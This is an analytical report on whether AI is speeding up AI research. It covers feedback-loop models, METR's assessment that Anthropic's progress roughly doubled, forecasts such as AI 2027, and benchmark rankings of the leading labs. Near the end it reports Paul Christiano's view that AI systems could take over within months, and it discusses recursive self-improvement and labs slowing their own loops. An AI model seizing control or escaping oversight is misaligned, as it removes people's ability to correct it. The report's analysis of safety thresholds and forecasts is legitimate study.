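Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research a year, so K grows at a rate proportional to A, and therefore to K^r. Each doubling of K requires twice as much research as the one before, but the research goes 2^r times as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

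| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling | Gain in efficiency after all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months | 4× |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 16× |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | 64× |

Acceleration sustains itself only if r, the number of times efficiency doubles per doubling of cumulative research effort, is greater than 1. At r = 1, efficiency grows exponentially and the capability index rises in a straight line. At r = 1.5, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months, though real research would hit some other limit long before then.

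A loop with r below 1 can still raise the pace if the supply of chips keeps growing. Each gain in efficiency leads to a further gain r times as large, so the total is 1 + r + r² + …, or 1/(1 − r), times the original gain. At r = 0.5, the loop eventually doubles the growth rate of efficiency, and the rate then stays there. A doubling of the pace is therefore not enough to show that progress will keep accelerating.

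Measuring r requires good figures for both research effort and efficiency, but estimates of efficiency growth range from about 2× to 50× a year, so r is very uncertain.

### The steps that don't speed up

The simple model also assumes that AI can speed up every part of research. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

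If AI makes 80% of research work ten times as fast, research as a whole goes 3.6 times as fast. Even if that 80% became instant, the remaining 20% would take as long as before, so research would go at most five times as fast. Similarly, if an experiment takes two days to program and two days to run, instant programming only halves the total time.

The slow step is often the run itself, because chips are expensive and several teams may be waiting for them. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt for combining labour and compute:

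overall speed-up = (speed-up of labour)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

The table compares it with the fixed 80% calculation, with compute held constant.

| Speed-up of labour | If only 80% of the work speeds up | Greenblatt's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1× | 1.8× |
| 10× | 3.6× | 3.5× |
| 100× | 4.8× | 12.6× |
| Unlimited | 5× | Unlimited |

Greenblatt's rule has no upper limit because it allows thinking to replace some experiments. A researcher with far more time to think can choose better tests or learn more from small ones. The two columns are nearly the same up to a tenfold speed-up, so today's data can't show which formula will hold when AI labour becomes much faster.

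Compute also changes the condition for a self-sustaining loop. If Greenblatt's exponents are right and experiments keep needing as much compute, research effort grows only as A^0.55, and r has to exceed 1.8. But a method that halves the compute needed to train a model may also halve the compute needed to train small test models. If efficiency gains reduce the compute needed for all experiments equally, r only has to exceed 1.

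Scale-dependent methods make such savings less likely, because small test runs may not reveal these methods' benefits. Such methods also make r hard to infer from past progress. Forethought put the doubling time for efficiency at about 7 months with growing training runs and 13 months with runs of a fixed size. If, for illustration, cumulative research effort doubled every year, r would be 1.7 using the first figure, well above the threshold, and 0.9 using the second, just below it.

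However, Forethought also argues that if each level of compute makes a new set of methods discoverable, the sets explored so far may be a poor guide to later ones. AI researchers working with training runs of 10³² FLOP might find many improvements that don't exist at 10²⁷. Scale dependence is therefore a reason to expect less from AI research on the chips available now, but it doesn't rule out a much faster loop after compute grows further.

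### The evidence before November 2026

Until METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026, most of the evidence came from the laboratories themselves. Anthropic reported in June that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. According to Tom's Hardware, the company also asked each new model to speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026. The code used in real training runs probably has much less room for improvement, because engineers have already spent years working on it.

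Kwa's note, published in July, tried to work out how much faster researchers must be if they write eight times as much code. He assumed that half of a researcher's time originally went on code, and that

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If other work stays the same, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research. The result hardly changes under other assumptions about how well code can substitute for other work. At one extreme, code is useless without a matching amount of other work. Researchers who spent all their time on that other half could at most double it, and so could use at most twice as much code. They would then have no reason to write eight times as much.

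The estimate depends much more on whether the new code is as useful as the old. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers who could use AI wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines for their tasks. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as wordy as before, the real increase is 4.4-fold and researchers are 2.1 times as productive. When code is easy to produce, people are also tempted to build things that hardly matter. Kwa settled on about 2.5×, which gives an overall speed-up of about 1.7× under Greenblatt's rule. Others at METR disagreed, and one colleague thought real code might have grown only 2.5-fold, which would make researchers about 1.6 times as productive.

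Surveys of staff gave higher figures. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses a claim that AI had raised productivity fourfold. Taken literally, the claim means that Anthropic would have been as well off without any AI if its technical staff could do everything, including meetings and thinking, at four times their normal speed. Redwood Research thought this very unlikely to be true. By Greenblatt's rule, a fourfold productivity gain would have roughly doubled the pace of research, but in April Anthropic itself put the effect well short of a doubling.

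People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In METR's early trial, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, and Anthropic's staff have far more practice with them, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust self-reports. In May, METR (2026) also criticized the survey in Anthropic's February risk report because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, but only because of other evidence.

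In September, Anthropic published a more direct measure, estimating that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The share is also weak evidence of how much faster the research became. If it corresponds to a share of working time, completing that 26% instantly would make the whole only 1.35 times as fast. To double the overall speed, AI would also have to speed up the work that people still led.

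OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". The company defines this as a system that works under human direction and completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to step in during more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

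*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reports one of the few independent tests. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 were given the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A further run on one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two papers are a tiny sample, and stronger models have come out since, but the result fits Anthropic's description of Claude as better at executing research than at directing it.

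The writer Ramez Naam argued in September that the data did not show the expected explosion, because he read the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. He had also questioned the apparent leap by Mythos Preview. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites his attempt to convert Anthropic's score to the public index, and suggests that Anthropic may tune its models more closely to its internal benchmarks. His criticism was reasonable for the models that outsiders could see at the time, but he had no access to Anthropic's unreleased ones.

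That month, more than 20 researchers took the possibility of rapid acceleration seriously in a joint paper. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They reported that, by some tentative extrapolations, AI systems will be carrying out months-long research projects by mid-2028. The range of signatories shows how widely people in the field share the concern, but the date depends on extending recent trends well beyond the tasks anyone has measured.

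### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic has set a threshold for extra safety measures at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its August risk report, the company concluded that its research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. It also lowered its confidence in this conclusion because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, Benzinga (2026) reported. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts that Anthropic then invited METR to examine the claim.

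According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on its assessment of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. They held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and efficiency, staff numbers and surveys. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

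METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, for its main measurement. The table compares the growth rate since October 2025 with the earlier rate.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
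| Other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | about 2× (1.3× or 3× would not surprise it) |

The first row means Anthropic made roughly two years of progress in one. In METR's comparison, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, the past year's gain on benchmarks equals the gain over the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

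The interval in that row leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. That assumption matters because an index of this kind has no natural unit. If the hardest tasks are closer together in difficulty than the analysts assume, the newest models have improved by less than their scores suggest. Varying the assumption produces the range from 1.1× to 2.9×, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

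METR has two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4×. The first is that Anthropic's earlier progress was faster than its scores show, which would make the later increase look too large. The second is that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other developers do, so a comparison with their scores would hide some of its progress. The first explanation is a serious problem for the 1.9× estimate, because an apparently slow start produces the same change in slope as a real acceleration.

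Unreleased models provide some of the best evidence that the change is lasting. With public models alone, the scores can look like a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at the old rate. METR added three later models, which it calls Models 2, 3 and 4, and their scores continued the steeper trend. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October. METR dated unreleased models by when most employees could use them, since that is when the models could start to help with research.

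These models also help reconcile METR's finding with the public index, which rose at a steady 14 points a year until September 2026. If the best released models started to improve 1.9 times as fast, the index would gain nearly 27 points a year and be about six points above the old trend within six months, enough for outsiders to notice.

### What made Anthropic faster

Anthropic used more compute each year, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration seen with Mythos Preview. Extra compute had seemed a plausible explanation before the assessment.

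If compute is excluded, everything else must have improved very quickly. In the earlier example, doubling the slope of the index without faster growth in compute required efficiency gains of 45× a year instead of 3×, which is possible but extraordinary. A less dramatic explanation is that Anthropic got much better at producing data and reinforcement learning tasks for the kinds of work that AECI tests. METR lists the index's focus on checkable tasks among the reasons it might be overestimating the acceleration, and limits its own estimate to well-specified tasks.

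METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate. METR stresses that this estimate is subjective and substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

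The interviews show how AI could have this effect. Brinsa recounts one researcher's explanation that some experiments were never run when coding a single idea took days. With AI's help, people now test far more ideas. But another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. In informal polls on the company's Slack, staff using the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

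METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. By Greenblatt's rule, a real twelvefold gain in labour would make research nearly four times as fast, about twice what METR found. Staff are probably overestimating the effect, or thinking mainly of the tasks where the model helps most.

The timing is the weakest part of the case for AI as the main cause. The index begins to rise faster in October 2025, and METR thinks other factors played a large role in the acceleration at that point. Rodriguez argues that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. That is plausible for a single breakthrough, but less so for hiring, since new staff stay and become more productive with experience. For METR's account to be right, AI must have become the main cause as the others faded. AI's growing use at Anthropic makes this believable,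 but the slope of the index can't confirm it.

METR initially had good reasons to expect no large acceleration, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on growing compute. But most of the people who worked on the assessment came to believe in the doubling.

METR's assessment found no evidence that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would become a significant bottleneck within 12 months. METR isn't confident in this finding, because its view changed several times as it received more detailed information. The newsletter thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic has enough chips for its experiments or has found ways to run them with less compute.

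### Evidence the public can't check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept control of its conclusions and could state where they depended on missing material. METR acknowledges that readers must rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety thresholds, replied on the day of publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He promised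 a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

His argument for secrecy is reasonable for the methods, but weaker for figures such as the share of progress that Anthropic's analysts attribute to AI. Publishing such figures would help outsiders check the estimate without telling a competitor what to build. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the outcome, because it listed its shares on 19 November, two weeks after METR's report, and investors may welcome faster progress even if safety researchers don't.

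The missing evidence matters most for judging whether Anthropic has passed its own threshold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its August risk report than in the public one. The private version's central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but says they may already have crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the assessment as her colleagues' work, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its line for "dramatic acceleration".

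### Whether the pace will keep rising

The assessment changed some forecasts considerably. Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15× to 1.3× in 2026, according to thezvi. Thezvi also argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's automation index and projected that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

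Todd's extrapolation depends on the hardest parts of research being as easy to automate as the parts Claude already leads. Kirgis and colleagues' results and Anthropic's own account of Claude's weak judgement are reasons to doubt that they are. METR was told that AI still contributes mainly by assisting people, although there are signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role. If a company automates 95% of its research and waits for people to do the rest, it can go at most 20 times as fast, and the remaining 5% may be choosing what to work on.

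Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops in AI research are not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration on their own. This is compatible with METR's finding because, as the calculation with r = 0.5 shows, a loop can double the rate of progress without each improvement speeding up research enough for the next to arrive sooner. Hiring and growth in compute also make it hard to isolate AI's contribution.

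Anthropic has started to deliberately slow parts of the loop. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of its next pre-training run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt. Amodei wrote that AI can't yet build its own successor but may be able to "in the near future".

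Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or the new one, and that the company decides for itself which research counts as safety work. The 14-day rule still matters if Anthropic follows it. The company finished Models 2, 3 and 4 within about four months, so two weeks is a noticeable part of the time between models. The effect will be smaller than that suggests, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

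The next few generations of models should help to distinguish the two kinds of loop. If r is above 1, Anthropic's pace should keep rising even without faster growth in staff or compute. If r is below 1, the pace should level off at some multiple of the old rate, perhaps close to the present one. The year of scores since October 2025 suggests that scores are rising faster than before, but a year is too short to show whether the rate itself is increasing.

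## Forecasts that combine the inputs, and how earlier ones fared

A forecaster who turns these trends into dates has to decide how fast compute will grow, how fast methods will improve, how much of the research AI will take over, and how capable a model must be to count. Most forecasters publish only the date, but Leopold Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project also published their assumptions, so anyone can check which parts of their forecasts were right.

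### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made his forecast in June 2024 in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first essay in the series *Situational Awareness*. He measured progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

He assumed that training compute and algorithmic efficiency would each keep growing by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2×. Each would then add two orders of magnitude over the four years from GPT-4 to the end of 2027. He thought compute might add a third order of magnitude if someone built a cluster costing more than $100 billion. His best guess for the total was about five orders of magnitude, or 100,000 times GPT-4's effective compute. That is about as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he compared to the difference between a preschool child and a clever secondary-school student.

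He also expected gains from "unhobbling", removing handicaps that stop a model from using abilities it already has. In 2024, for example, models had no information about the company they were used in, couldn't work on a problem for long and could barely operate a computer. He found these gains hard to put on the same scale, but thought they would turn chatbots into something like remote employees. He concluded that by 2027 models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher.

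His figure for compute was roughly right. At 3.2× a year, the largest runs would have reached 56 times GPT-4's compute by September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra is roughly estimated to have used 43 times. But growth was uneven. In the autumn of 2025, when his rate gives 18 times, most of the best models had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Estimates of efficiency vary too much to check his 3.2× figure for efficiency.

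At nine index points per order of magnitude, these two inputs alone would have raised the frontier by nine points a year, but it gained 14. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning (RL), a source he had predicted. He wrote that "a small amount of RL" might teach a model to plan and correct its own errors, and OpenAI released o1-preview three months later. He also named a shortage of text as the main risk, and guessed that laboratories would get around it with methods such as synthetic data and RL, as they have so far.

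He was too optimistic about how efficiently models would think. He treated each token as a word of a person's inner monologue, at 100 tokens a minute, so a few million tokens would match months of work. At that rate, an hour and a half of work takes 9,000 tokens. Ord guessed that o3 used around a million tokens on tasks of that length.

The other two handicaps have been harder to remove. Models still can't learn a job the way a new employee does, and they have improved at using computers much more slowly than at coding. The forecast has a year left, but OpenAI's "research intern" is still far from doing a researcher's whole job.

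### A model of coding automation

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who also used to work at OpenAI, starts from a milestone. An "automated coder" exists once the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. In August 2026 the group's preferred way of dating this milestone was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the company's programmers. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

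months = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2× today, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20×. The uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Each of the other rows in the table changes one of his values.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Automated coder |
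|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5 months | 20× | May 2028 |
| 2× | 3.5 months | 20× | November 2027 |
| 2× | 5 months | 32× | September 2028 |
| 4× | 5 months | 20× | September 2027 |
| 1.04× | 5 months | 20× | spring 2030 |

The last two rows use the average from an Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 and the low end of a METR trial. The date therefore shifts by more than two and a half years depending on how much AI is assumed to help programmers today, which nobody has measured well. The doubling time is no more certain. Estimates from surveys of Anthropic staff rose from 1.25× to 4× in seven months, which implies a doubling every two months, but the first survey covered only heavy users of Claude Code. The group lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues.

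The full model adds recursive self-improvement, in which AI first takes over coding and later also choosing which experiments to run, a skill the group calls research taste. The model assumes that data improves in step with algorithms. Co-author Eli Lifland guesses that modelling data separately would move the forecast a little later.

The group made two other estimates of how capable an automated coder must be, one from METR's time horizons and one from revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 index points. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found somewhat reassuring. But the same people chose the parameters for all three, and each method relies on the same projection of effective compute, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

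### How AI 2027 has fared

The group is best known for an earlier forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story in which AI fully automates coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later because the actual date could fall decades after 2027 and only a year or two before it. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

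In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the growth of each measurable quantity with its growth in the AI 2027 scenario. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, but they considered this a worse indicator. With more data, they raised the overall figure to about 75% in July 2026, and the group's August update gave a range of 70–90%.

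The average combines very different results. The newsletter Second Thoughts points out that it mostly reflects quantities such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. AI's speed-up of research, on which the whole story depends, had reached only 17% of the predicted level. Revenue was at 80% and later rose above the prediction. The research figure is low partly because the group has since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began.

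AI 2027's forecast was therefore somewhat too fast in its first year, and the evidence for its main cause was poor. Its authors moved their dates later, and at the start of 2026 they expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) soon moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount.

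### The revision after METR's report

The largest revision came on 10 November, five days after METR reported that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, probably mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone has raised the pace to 1.7 times its historical level, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance.

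All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

Their forecasts for the superhuman researcher range from February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method. Extending staff estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures for automated research gives late 2027. A straight-line projection of research taste gives July or September 2027. The full model gives February 2027 when they keep only the simulations in which AI has sped up progress by 1.7 times by November 2026.

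The February date is the least trustworthy because it comes from the most extreme runs of a model that had just been badly wrong. The authors looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion. The 1.7× figure is also uncertain because it depends on METR's guess that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. If the overall acceleration were only 1.3×, the low end of what METR considers plausible, AI's contribution would be about 1.24×, within the range Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had already expected for 2026.

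The simpler extrapolations are harder to dismiss, because some of them don't depend on further acceleration. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that the yearly gain of Anthropic's models on the company's own index rose from about 15 points to about 29. If that rate continues, 2027 will bring about as much progress as two years at the earlier rate.

Other forecasters moved their dates earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz worries that some people who ignored what the laboratories had been saying for months are now overreacting.

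### Wrong about the pace, or wrong about the cause

A forecaster can be right about how fast models will improve but wrong about why, or the reverse. In late 2024 many people said that pre-training had hit a wall. They were partly right, because for a while larger pre-training runs improved models less than developers had hoped. But anyone who inferred that overall progress would slow was wrong. As Todd notes, Epoch AI dates the start of the faster trend to early 2024.

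People who expected GPT-4.5's scale to be decisive made the opposite mistake. They were right that progress would continue but wrong about its source. They also expected too much from the added compute. Redwood Research describes GPT-4.5 as perhaps the only model of its time with clearly ten times GPT-4's effective compute, which is far less than the usual step between GPT generations. At nine index points per tenfold increase, GPT-4.5 should have gained about as much as eight months of recent progress, which is useful but not decisive.

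Expert panels have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. When MATH, a set of competition problems, appeared in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of them. The MATH paper said larger models were unlikely to be enough and new algorithms would probably be needed. According to Aschenbrenner, forecasts made that August for June 2022 fell well short of the result, which was about 50%. Google's Minerva reached that score with a large language model, extra mathematical text and a vote among many answers, so the paper was wrong about both how fast scores would rise and what would raise them.

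In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, also said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its panel was substantially underestimating progress. A median date comes without a stated cause, so it is hard to tell which assumption the experts got wrong.

Laboratories tend to err in the other direction, predicting advances too early. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argued that Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 was unlikely to come true. At the end of November 2026, Amodei still thought AI couldn't build its own successor, which leaves very little time for the prediction to come true. The prediction that continual learning would be solved in 2026 also looks too early, though that is little evidence about whether solving it would cause a jump in capability.

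Greenblatt had expected models to manage software tasks about four times as long as METR's measurements suggested when the results were easy and cheap to check. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he revises that factor to around 20. On randomly chosen work inside AI companies, he thinks models manage tasks only a half to a third as long as METR's figure. By his estimates, the same model can therefore manage tasks 40 to 60 times as long on the first kind of work as on the second.

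This gap explains part of the dispute over whether the forecasts match reality. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on real work at OpenAI and Google. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's models could complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's chart implied. Naam thinks the gap is widening, while Greenblatt thought it wasn't growing rapidly. Naam's data are closer to the work that matters, but they include little from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

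### Where forecasters stand

The table lists current forecasts and the input each depends on most. The first three date from after METR's report, and the others from before it. Metaculus is a public forecasting site, and superforecasters are people with strong records in forecasting competitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures come from its June 2026 report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, and Ord's come from a discussion of his work on the Effective Altruism Forum.

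| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Depends mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown | AI speeding up research |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Very rapid progress very soon | AI speeding up research |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat less likely than not | AI speeding up research |
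| Todd | Spring 2026 | Something like general AI in 3–4 years on trend, or 1–2 if progress accelerates | Whether the acceleration lasts |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" in August 2028, "first general AI system" in October 2032 | No single input |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | General AI in 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | No single input |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Reported June 2026 | The same in 2047 | No single input |
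| Ord | 2026 | "Appreciable slowing" from 2027 | The cost of more compute |

### Why the same data give different dates

Much of this spread arises because the forecasts have different targets. A superhuman AI researcher only has to excel at AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute requires AI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The later of the two Metaculus questions also requires a robot that can assemble a model car. A forecaster could expect a superhuman AI researcher by 2028 and still expect the robot to take several more years.

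How much the target matters depends on the expected pace. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one target needs a model 40 index points above today's best and a harder one needs 80.

| Pace of progress | Time to gain 40 points | Time to gain 80 points |
|---|---|---|
| 27 points a year, and doubling every year | 1.0 years | 1.6 years |
| Steady 27 points a year | 1.5 years | 3.0 years |
| Steady 14 points a year | 2.9 years | 5.7 years |
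| 14 points for one year, then 5.7 a year | 5.6 years | 12.6 years |

In the first row, research speed-ups compound and the harder target takes only seven months longer, so the choice of definition hardly matters. In the last row, compute stops growing after a year while efficiency keeps growing 3× a year, and the harder target takes seven years longer. All four rows start from the same model, and a year of data from Anthropic can't yet rule out any of them for the industry as a whole.

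Forecasters also disagree about when growth in compute will slow and how soon AI progress would slow after it. Ord expects a slowdown from 2027 because laboratories have used up the cheap increases in reinforcement learning. METR found that faster growth in compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, which counts somewhat against Ord's view because it suggests that better methods and data can still speed up progress. Redwood Research expected compute growth to slow around 2029 and guessed that AI progress would slow two or three years later. That would be 2031 or 2032, long after the dates that Kokotajlo and Lifland now give.

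## Which laboratories lead

Most forecasts of AI progress describe what the leading company will achieve, but which company leads depends on the measure. In late November 2026, Anthropic had the top model on one major ranking and OpenAI had the top model on another. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, had the largest known data centre, while Google probably had the most AI chips. Companies also use internal models that may be stronger than any they sell.

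### Released models

Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index combines nine tests covering programming, office work, factual knowledge and scientific research. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, the highest of 74 models (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, eight days after Fable 5.2, is second with 62. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 60 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

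OpenAI leads on GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis. It has 206 very hard tasks from fields where the firm expects AI to be most valuable, such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 19.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Fable 5.2.

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
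|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 65 | 62 | 60 |
| GDPx | 16.4% | 19.3% | 10.9% |
| AA-Robotics (understanding and planning physical tasks) | 75 | 79 | – |
| RoboDojo (controlling a simulated robot)* | 64.9% | 29.8% | – |
| FrontierSWE v2 (software engineering)* | 69.9% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows)* | 51.4% | 41.4% | 53.9% |

The rows with an asterisk use figures from Anthropic's launch of Fable 5.2, as reported by Hindustan Times, so they show OpenAI's older GPT-6 Astra. The top two on GDPx are about six tasks apart, which could be chance. Google trails OpenAI by 8.4 points, which is less likely to be chance.

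OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hold the top six places on GDPx. Meta has come close to them in programming. In September its Muse Spark 1.3 roughly matched GPT-6 Astra's score of 67 on an index of coding agents, where Claude Fable 5.1 led with 70, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). SpaceXAI has not led any of these rankings.

### Why the rankings disagree

The order of laboratories in an index depends on how much each test counts. Suppose an index contained only FrontierSWE and AutomationBench. Fable 5.2 beats Gemini 4 Carbon by 8.7 points on the first and loses by 2.5 on the second, so Gemini would come first only if AutomationBench made up more than 78% of the total. With three or four laboratories and nine tests, there are many more ways for the weights to change the order.

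Scores also depend on how much reasoning a model does. Fable 5.2 earned its 65 points at maximum effort, which took 44 minutes and $26.54 per task. thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* points out that Fable ties with GPT-6.2 Astra at 62 when run one setting lower. Companies can use these differences in their advertising. OpenAI said GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on a test of professional work at about 5% of the cost. But IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that OpenAI ran Astra below maximum effort and compared it with Fable at maximum, where extra reasoning is most expensive. Astra's score also covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered only 113.

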